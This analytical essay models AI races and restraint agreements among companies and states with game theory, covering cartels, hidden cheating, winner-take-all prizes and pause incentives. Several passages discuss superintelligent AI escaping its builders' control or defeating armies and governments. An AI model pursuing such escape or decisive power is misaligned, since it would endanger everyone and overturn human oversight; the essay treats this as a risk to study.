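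The fact that cartels are profitable does not prove that an AI slowdown would be. A price-fixing cartel profits immediately by charging customers more, whereas a slowdown might reduce sales of new models. But a slowdown would also save on training costs and let companies earn money from each existing model for longer before a better one replaced it. Whether a company would profit overall depends on the size of these effects, which differs between companies.

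### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose that two companies agree to restrain AI development. Each earns 10 per period while both keep to the agreement. A company that cheats earns 16 for one period, after which the agreement breaks down for good and each earns 6. Let *δ* be the value a company puts today on a profit of 1 in the next period. Keeping to the agreement is worth

*10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)*

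and cheating is worth

*16 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ)*

Multiplying both by *1 − δ* shows that keeping to the agreement is at least as good when *10 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 6δ*, which simplifies to *δ ≥ 0.6*. The companies must therefore value the next period at 0.6 or more of this one. In general, *δ* must be at least

*(cheating profit − restraint profit)/(cheating profit − breakdown profit)*

which here is 6/10.

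Ivaldi and colleagues relate *δ* to the interest rate. A company that can borrow and lend at 20% a year, and faces no other risk, values a dollar of next year's profit at 1/1.2, or 0.83, of a dollar today. If a period is a year, that is above the minimum of 0.6, and the agreement would hold at interest rates of up to 67%.

The risk of a shared accident can also make restraint easier to sustain. If cheating adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each company 30, the cheat's expected profit falls from 16 to 13, and the minimum *δ* needed for restraint falls to 0.43.

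Minding a rival's gain makes the agreement harder to keep, as in the earlier repeated game. If the victim earns 2 in the period when the other company cheats, subtracting *r* times the rival's profit from every figure raises the required *δ* to 0.73 at an *r* of 0.25, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.75. Companies with a 20% interest rate could therefore keep this agreement even if they minded each other's gains, as long as *r* was no higher than 0.5.

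Having more companies can make restraint harder to sustain, which partly offsets Snidal's result. In the basic model of Ivaldi and colleagues, *n* companies share a market equally. If one undercuts the rest, it takes the whole market for a period, and nobody makes a profit afterwards. The required *δ* is *1 − 1/n*, which is 0.5 for two companies, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. It rises because each company has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others. Having more competitors may therefore make a company less concerned about any one of them but more tempted to cheat.

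Unequal market shares cause a similar problem, since a company with a share *s* needs a *δ* of at least *1 − s*, or 0.9 if it has a tenth of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that unequal shares usually come from differences in cost or quality, which also make collusion harder. Smaller developers would probably put the most strain on an AI agreement.

### Agreements that limit research

Critics of the cartel argument object that most cartels restrict the sale of an existing product, whereas a company that agrees to limit research does not know what discoveries it is giving up. Ivaldi and colleagues themselves conclude that collusion is harder in innovative markets.

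The best reply is a case from the car industry. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for colluding with Daimler to hold back diesel emission controls that use AdBlue, a fluid that treats exhaust gases. Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act*, a law firm's commentary, describes how the manufacturers agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and ranges and on average fluid consumption, and exchanged sensitive information that removed uncertainty about what the others would do. The collusion lasted five years. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021), another law firm's account, notes that this was the first European cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development.

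So competitors can agree to limit a technology as well as its price. But these manufacturers already had the better technology and chose not to compete in using it, which is easier than not pursuing a promising line of research. A tank's size is also visible on the finished car. The Associated Press reported in *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion* (2021) that Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. The case makes it plausible that AI companies could limit what they release, but it is weaker evidence that they could limit what they try to discover.

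### Cheating that nobody sees

Secret research is a more serious difficulty, because the threat of retaliation can deter only breaches that someone would detect. If a breach stays hidden for *m* periods and earns the cheat 16 in each, the condition becomes *δᵐ ≥ 0.6*. At a *δ* of 0.83 a year, the agreement survives breaches that stay hidden for two years (0.69) but not for three (0.58). This may overstate how well the agreement holds up, since a hidden research lead could grow each year.

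Even when companies act openly, a breach may be hard to identify. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats companies as either cooperating or defecting, when in practice there may be no clear line between the two. Two years is also a long time if the industry changes completely every six months, and they warn that very rapid progress could make the situation more like a game played only once.

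Defenders of the view can answer that a company eventually has to sell something. A state can benefit from a secret weapon by keeping it for a war, but a secret AI model brings in no revenue until customers use it, and by then competitors can see it. This is a good answer for ordinary products, but it fails if the company uses the hidden model to speed up its own research, because the company then benefits long before anyone else knows the model exists.

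Jervis recommends inspection and splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check on the other before going further and loses little if the other cheats. AI companies could replace a two-year pause with a series of three-month pauses, each conditional on an inspection. They could also start with less demanding forms of cooperation. Felstead's list includes testing each other's models (which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025), sharing incident reports, and pausing development if a model crosses an agreed danger threshold. A company gains little by cheating on the first two, so they are a fairly safe way to build trust before attempting the third.

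### Bankruptcy as elimination

Companies can also die. If cheating drives the other company out of business, nobody is left to retaliate, and the cheat may go on earning 16 indefinitely. Let *e* be the chance that a single breach does this. The condition for keeping the agreement becomes

*δ(1 − e) ≥ 0.6*

At a *δ* of 0.83, the agreement holds if *e* is at most 28%. If *e* is above 40%, the agreement fails however patient the parties are.

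A single breach will rarely ruin a large company. Even when a company fails, its researchers find other jobs, its creditors can sell its technology, and its shareholders lose only what they invested. Any other competitors remain in the market. Bankruptcy is thus a much smaller loss than conquest, and a company's leaders have less reason to go to extremes to avoid it.

The danger is greater when a company is already in trouble. Jervis remarks that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to leave the stag hunt for a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A developer that will run out of money unless it impresses investors within months is in a similar position. It may put little value on profits two years away because it does not expect to survive that long. An agreement between well-funded companies could hold for years and then fail when one of them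 runs short of cash. If a breach could win an all-or-nothing prize, even a rich company might put the chance of eliminating its rivals above 40%.

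## The view that belief in an all-or-nothing AGI prize makes commercial rivalry zero-sum

The case for restraint among companies depends on how much a company loses by coming second, and it usually loses no more than its investment. Some people think AGI would change that because it could do research, plan military operations and help design its own successors. The first company to build it might therefore gain far more than customers. A company that expects this has as much reason as a state to fear a rival's progress, even if the two companies began by competing for sales.

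### Two meanings of winner-take-all

In a winner-take-all contest, the first to finish gets nearly the whole prize. People who call the race to AGI winner-take-all may mean either of two prizes.

One possible prize is a monopolised market, in which the winner sells nearly all the world's AI services and its competitors go bankrupt or survive on very little. But courts still enforce contracts, and governments can tax the winner, control its prices or break it up. Investors who fear backing the wrong company can buy shares in several.

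The other prize is a decisive advantage over all rivals, including governments. Nobody could then enforce the law against the winner, and even its shareholders would get only what it chose to give them.

Competition for a market gives companies reasons to wait as well as to hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantages of being first can lead AI companies to release products too early, but that they may also hold back to learn from rivals' experiments. In some older models of research races, rivals facing enough uncertainty all put off investing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that AGI is different because the first to build it would dominate the second in military, political and economic affairs. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the example of a product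 with a 50% chance of exploding, which nobody would build for a normal market but rivals might build if the prize were the world.

However, a commercial prize can be enough to cause a dangerous race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan attributes roughly two thirds of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, and most of the rest to each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

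These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, and then chose the strength of competition that would make them do so. Still, the model shows that companies don't have to seek world domination to race. Belief in a decisive advantage matters for the stronger claim that coming second would be as bad for a company as for a state.

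### What developers have said about the prize

OpenAI's founders feared from the start that one company might control AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails released by OpenAI and in Musk's lawsuit against it. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that he and others had created OpenAI to keep the power of AI from being "controlled by any one company or person".

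By 2017 the founders also feared one another. Musk wanted most of the shares in a planned for-profit company and the job of chief executive. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected in an email that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). A longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* describes OpenAI's goal as making the future good and avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman added that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, a fear that went beyond commercial monopoly.

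OpenAI wanted a lead of its own. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to a new chip design. He wrote that with enough money, the company had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, its reply to one of Musk's court filings.

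In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. That prediction is about a lead over competitors, not necessarily power over governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to describing power over governments in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He argued that a country might be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

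Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026 and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon backed him. All four could still have believed in the prize, because a company that thinks a rival could win everything has good reason not to slow down alone but may still welcome a limit that binds everyone.

The early emails are probably better evidence of belief than the investor pitch, since OpenAI's founders were writing in private and Anthropic was trying to raise money. But the founders were also bargaining over who would run OpenAI, and the two sides later released emails to support their cases in court. The emails show that fear of an AGI dictatorship helped create one frontier developer. It is harder to tell how much that fear drives the companies today.

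### How a large prize ends the repeated game

In the earlier repeated game, a company earned 10 per period under restraint. If it cheated, it earned 16 once and 6 per period after that. A company kept the agreement if it valued the next period at least 60% as much as the present one.

Now suppose that a company that cheats also expects to gain 90 from reaching AGI first. Its payoff in the period when it cheats rises from 16 to 106, and the required weight on the next period becomes

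*(106 − 10)/(106 − 6) = 0.96*

The agreement would then hold only at interest rates of about 4% a year or less, assuming that a period is a year and there is no other risk. A much smaller prize also makes restraint difficult.

| Extra prize for the cheat | Required weight on the next period | Highest interest rate at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 14 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.92 | 9% |
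| 90 | 0.96 | 4% |

At an interest rate of 20%, keeping the agreement forever is worth 60 to a company. Cheating is worth 46 without the extra prize and 136 with a prize of 90.

The 90 is an average, so the company need not be confident of winning. It could represent a 10% chance of a prize worth 900, or a 1% chance of one worth 9,000. People who think AGI could be worth more than everything companies now sell can easily imagine such figures.

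The calculation assumes that the other company can still retaliate. A company with a decisive advantage could prevent retaliation, as in the earlier case of bankruptcy, and cheating would then be the better choice at any interest rate.

The example may overstate the temptation, because restraint would only delay the prize. Suppose two companies that keep the agreement reach AGI safely ten years later, and each has an even chance of winning the 90. At a 20% interest rate, that chance is worth about 7 today, so the agreement is worth 67. Even if they reached AGI after only two years, the agreement would be worth 91, well short of 136.

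### A race between teams that mind each other's success

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race in which the first AI is so powerful that only the winner's choices matter. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum of *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds AI first, so a team can compensate for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

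Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Like the relative-gains weight *r*, enmity (*e*) reduces the value an actor sees in an outcome that favours its rival. A team may have a high *e* because it dislikes the rival's success or because it expects no benefit from an AI that the rival owns. Only the first reason is a concern with relative gains in the strict sense, but the model doesn't distinguish between the two.

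Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse/μ*. But it already had a *1/n* chance of winning, and its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it *ε/n*. Gain and cost are equal when

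*s = μ/(en)*

The chance of disaster is therefore *1 − μ/(en)*, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. It rises with enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*). It falls as *μ* rises, because winning then depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for when each team knows only its own capability and for when every team knows the capabilities of all the others. The table applies their formulas with *μ* set to 2, which means that the largest possible gap in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

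| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no capability is known | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close competitor also has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

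Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With a *μ* of 4 and an *e* of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Information makes the race in this model more dangerous, but the teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other. The finding is therefore a poor argument against inspecting AI companies. In a repeated race, information also lets rivals hold each other to a promise. Fudenberg and Koh study companies that can speed up or pause at any time, and find that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

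### Racing at an expected loss

Tan's model is about the last step of the race, when two players each decide whether to deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of building it and *p* the chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. If it is safe, the player that deploys second still gets a share *S* of the value. The first player expects

*(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I*

and the second expects

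*SpV − (1 − p)D*

Both lines contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, *(1 − p)D*, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better if *V* is above *I/((1 − 2S)p)*, however large *D* is. But the first player expects an overall profit only if *V* is above *(I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p)*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though it expects an overall loss.

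For example, suppose that the second player gets nothing, AGI has an even chance of being safe, building it costs 10 and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The suicide region runs from a *V* of 20 to one of 120. At 100, the first player expects to lose 10 and the second to lose 50, so both want to be first. If each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe instead, the region runs from 20 to 220, so rivals race at a loss over a wider range.

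Tan contrasts the race to deploy AGI with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. A player that holds back from deploying AGI can't count on surviving, because its rival may deploy it and cause the same catastrophe.

If the second player's share is 40%, as it might be in an ordinary market, players want to go first only when *V* is above 100, instead of 20. In the example, a share of about 45% would make private decisions match what is best for the two players together. Tan's alternative is to make the first player post collateral, which it loses if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To match the joint interest, the collateral would have to be twice *D*, or 200 in the example, which is twenty times the cost of building AGI. Tan accepts that nobody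 could post enough to cover global ruin, but thinks smaller amounts would still help.

The cancellation assumes that the other player is about to deploy. If neither deploys, both avoid the cost and the catastrophe, and each gets 0, which is better than losing 10. A player that was sure its rival would wait would therefore wait too, even in the suicide region. Suppose that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first and so expects to lose 30. Waiting is then the better choice for a player that thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to wait.

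This is an assurance game, and it happens to require the same confidence as the earlier example. Tan does not deny that players might cooperate before a race starts. The model assumes that the opponent is already accelerating and cannot be deterred. That may describe the final weeks of a race between rivals that cannot observe each other, but it is a strong assumption about companies that can still talk, inspect each other or ask a government to impose a common limit.

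### How the number of companies affects the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but reduces the risk of catastrophe once somebody reaches it. According to an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, the model assumes companies believe that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe.

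Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more companies speeds up the race and makes the resulting AGI more dangerous, because each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed. They also find that once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value to a company of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but companies keep racing.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and every company loses 150 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% with two companies in the race and 50% with six, the winner's expected result falls from a gain of 50 to a loss of 25. But a company that drops out while someone else wins expects to lose 75, so it stays in. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well "hope to be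 the one that wins".

The effect of policy also depends on whether the number of companies exceeds the critical size. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies, it may also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but above the critical size it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Nobody has measured whether the number of frontier developers today is above or below the critical size.

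Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, unlike Tan, allow that companies can influence one another. If one company can credibly commit to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too, and all can end up better off. In Gan's model, however, if one company adopts the pace that would suit all three, the others slow only part of the way to that pace, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule.

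*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches nearly the opposite result about the number of players. Each player chooses how much to restrain its technology, and the least restrained player alone determines the risk of a catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a player's chances of winning. Two players can be the worst case when the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. With more players, a small increase in one player's strength is less likely to decide the winner. The benefit of loosening restrictions a little is proportional to *(n − 1)/n²*, where *n* is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

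The two results differ partly because the later model divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies and lets them choose how much to spend on speed. The earlier model has no fixed pool, and additional players bring their own technology. The effect of the number of companies on safety seems to depend on what each new company adds, so it seems risky to assume that either mergers or new entrants make AI safer in general.

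Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation as one policy that could help in some circumstances. But fear of a single dominant company led Musk and Altman to start OpenAI. A merger could make the remaining companies more afraid of each other, and a model with a fixed prize would not include that effect.

### Why winner-take-all is not the same as zero-sum

None of these models is zero-sum, even when only one company can win the prize. The rivals can also lose together, so an agreement can help them both.

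In the Armstrong model, two teams with no information about capabilities would both sign an enforceable agreement to take full precautions, even at full enmity (*μ* = 1), when a rival's success is worth nothing to them. Without the agreement, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner's AI has an even chance of working, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5.

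*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, similarly argues that the risk of losing control of AI can keep the race from being a prisoner's dilemma, even if the winner gains at the loser's expense.

The heads of the largest developers have acknowledged this shared danger. In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

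The common interest is fragile, however, if the rivals also care about relative gains. In Tan's example with *V* at 100 and *D* at 100, a player that deploys while the other waits loses 10, and the other loses 50. With a relative-gains weight of *r*, this outcome is worth *−10 + 50r* to the player that deploys, compared with 0 if both wait. That player therefore prefers to deploy when *r* is above 0.2, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm from a catastrophe is 200 instead, the losses are 60 and 100, and the threshold rises to 0.6. A greater shared danger supports restraint here because the players prevent it if both wait. The catastrophe cancels out completely, and the rivalry is zero-sum, only when *r* is 1.

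Fudenberg and Koh also find that danger can produce restraint. In their model, two companies each earn more as their own AI improves and less as their rival's does. A disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible once the more advanced AI gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing course alone, and companies that start level cannot sustain joint restraint. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and joint restraint are possible. When the risk is high, the companies can sustain joint restraint but not a race.

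Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed at which safety advances, compared with a top speed of 1 for AI. From a level start at the safety threshold, both companies do at least as well by pacing as by racing for ever if the effective risk of disaster per unit of time is at least

*(1 − g)(α − β)*

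With a *g* of 0.5, an *α* of 0.3 and a *β* of 0.1, the figure is 0.10. If *β* rises to 0.2, the figure falls to 0.05. Companies that do each other more commercial harm have less to gain from advancing together, so a smaller danger is enough to make them both prefer pacing. They may still fail to achieve it, since each could also gain more by pulling ahead.

The race in this model has no end, so a company that falls behind can catch up, and one that gets ahead can pause. In Tan's model, the players reach a point after which the loser can do nothing. The belief in an all-or-nothing prize matters most if such a point exists and a company could reach it before anyone responded.

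The common interest also depends on what the people in charge count as a loss. In the repeated game with a prize of 90 and an interest rate of 20%, cheating was worth 136 and restraint 60. Suppose cheating might immediately cause a catastrophe that destroys the company, while restraint carries no such risk. A company that cared only about its profits would keep the agreement only if the chance of catastrophe were above 56%. A chief executive who also cared about staying alive, or about other people, would keep it even if the chance were far lower.

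### Racing on a mistaken belief

A company can break an agreement because it believes in a prize that does not exist. If it expects an extra 90 from cheating but there is no such prize, it gets 16 once and 6 in each later period, which is worse than keeping the agreement at any interest rate below 67%. Restraint has already broken down by the time the company learns that there is no prize.

Some expectations in the early correspondence turned out wrong. In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would likely pass 10% within two to three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In July 2017 Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. In the same email he asked the company to increase the number of graphics processors it used for training from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible.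 The robotics forecast was wrong, but the demand for more computing power was real, and a rival that saw it had reason to respond.

Musk's advice is sensible for a company that fears elimination, since underestimating a dangerous rival would hurt it more than overestimating a harmless one. But if every company follows it, each sees the others' preparations as confirmation that they are dangerous and speeds up again. OpenAI's founders set out to prevent one company from controlling AGI, and in doing so they created another competitor. After falling out with them, Musk started xAI, a further competitor, in 2023.

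A company that does not believe in the prize may still race if it thinks its rival believes in it, because it can then expect the rival to cheat. In the earlier example, a company that keeps the agreement while the other cheats earns 2 in that period, compared with 6 if both race. Evidence that AI leads do not last could reduce the pressure to race, but only if the companies accept it and know that their rivals do too.

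### Trusting one's own safety more

The models discussed so far assume that an AI catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins, or that safety depends only on how hard a company races. But many developers think their own company would be more careful than the others. Tan notes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified taking part in the race on such grounds. Amodei argued that a company at the frontier has more influence over the industry's safety standards.

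Tan adds this belief to the model by giving each player two estimates of the chance that AGI would be safe, *p₁* if it deploys and *p₂* if its rival does. If the second player gets no share of the prize, going first is better than going second by

*p₁V − I + D(p₁ − p₂)*

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a company has an *r* of 0 and no interest in power or profit, and puts no value on the prize, so that *V* is 0. Suppose also that building AGI costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 200. The company still wants to go first if it thinks that someone else is about to build AGI and that its own AI is more than 5 percentage points likelier to be safe.

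When a company believes it is safer than its rivals, a worse potential catastrophe gives it more reason to race. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, a difference in risk of just over one percentage point is enough to make the company race. For the same reason, Tan expects a serious accident to speed up the race if it raises companies' estimates of that loss and each believes it is safer than its rivals, even though they can't all be right.

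Dividing the prize would not weaken this motive, since the company does not want the prize. Proof that a rival takes good precautions might weaken it, and so might sharing safety research, because both would narrow the difference between *p₁* and *p₂*. Altman's reason for starting OpenAI in 2015, that someone other than Google should build AGI first, fits both this kind of mistrust and a fear of domination. The two motives look the same from the outside, because a company that would gladly let a trustworthy rival win may race as hard as one that wants to rule.

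## The view that military rivals can also gain from shared restraint

A government that holds back in AI might be overpowered by one that does not, so shared restraint looks much harder for states than for companies. But *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that an AI catastrophe would also hurt the state that caused it. Earlier weapons such as missiles mainly harm the other side, whereas an AI that escaped control would threaten both sides. If that danger is large enough, a government that cares only about its own survival should want both sides to hold back.

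### Why a race could endanger the state that wins it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. The case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid to race.

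One danger of a race to superintelligence is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the conflict small. China would not have this reason to attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but that would be difficult at the necessary scale. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security would stop spies from erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

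The other main danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. A lead is likely to be decisive only if capabilities improve very fast, and such rapid improvement leaves the least time to learn how to control them. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controllable superintelligence would give a few people enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

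The argument about war is less certain than the argument about control. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that many officials regard as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher also argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme are not credible, because neither country could carry them out without using nuclear weapons.

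Experts also disagree about whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. If Fearon is right, a preventive war is less likely, but a state would also gain less from winning the race. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, Sarah Kreps suggests that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

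### How much trust the two sides would need

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the other will too, whereas the threshold in the earlier examples was two thirds. Concern about the rival's gain would change little, since a state would race against a restrained rival only if its relative-gains weight *r* were above 0.8.

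These figures depend heavily on the low value of racing alone. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be 50% sure that the other would show restraint, and an *r* of just over 0.1 would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also show why a government might race when there is no agreement. Suppose the United States thinks that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, that China would have a 20% chance of building one if the United States held back, and that Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction. It would then choose to build. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse that choice, even if some risk of cheating remained.

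Inspections could provide some of this confidence, but they have to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would be nearly impossible for AI in general, which armies and civilians both use, but easier for superintelligence. A project on that scale would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep their military computers elsewhere. They accept that inspection would become harder if developers learned to build superintelligence with less computing power, which Rendall and colleagues expect to happen in the long run.

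If American and Chinese leaders are in an assurance game, each side's beliefs about the other matter as much as the technology. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans insist that a race is under way.

The argument is weakest when a government expects a useful lead rather than a decisive one. The government might build such a lead slowly enough to keep control of the AI, and could still use it to bully a rival. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals can keep up with gradual progress. If they cannot, a race could be tempting but much less dangerous than the argument requires.

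### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how dangerous superintelligence must be before a pause serves a state's own interests. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. If the winner's AI stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets *1 − W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Coming second is as good as winning when *W* is 0 and worth nothing when *W* is 1. If the winner's AI escapes control, both states lose *C*.

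The frontrunner's advantage in capability, *Δ*, covers such things as computing power and research progress. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))*

Here *σ* stands for technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability adds to a state's chance of winning. Two equally capable states each have an even chance. A state that pauses takes full precautions, so its AI is safe if that state wins. A racing state's AI is safe with a probability of 0.85, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Skipping precautions helps a racing state as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would.

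Suppose the states are level, the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) and *σ* is 0.2. If both pause, each expects 0.5. If only one pauses, the other's chance of winning rises to 67.9%. The racer then expects

*0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15C)*

If an uncontrolled superintelligence is half as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 0.5), this comes to 0.526, and racing is better than pausing even if the other side is certain to pause. If the harm equals the value of a safe win (*C* = 1), the figure falls to 0.475, and a state that trusts its rival to pause does better by pausing too. The table shows all the outcomes for one state in these two cases and in a third, where the harm is three times the value of a safe win.

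| Outcome | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races alone | 0.526 | 0.475 | 0.272 |
| Both race | 0.350 | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| It pauses alone | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.015 |

The first case is a prisoner's dilemma, and the second is an assurance game in which a state should pause only if it is about 70% sure that its rival will. In the third, each state should pause whatever the other does, because a careful state still has some chance of winning and preventing the catastrophe. The game changes at a *C* of 0.76 and again at 2.16. The lower threshold comes from

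*C = (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − P/P′) − 1*

where *s* is the safety of a racer's AI and *P′* is the racer's chance of winning against a state that pauses. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. With a *W* of 0.7, they fall to 0.23 and 1.22. Greater certainty about what it takes to win raises them, to 1.59 and 8.86 if *σ* is 0.1, because cutting corners then improves a racer's chances more.

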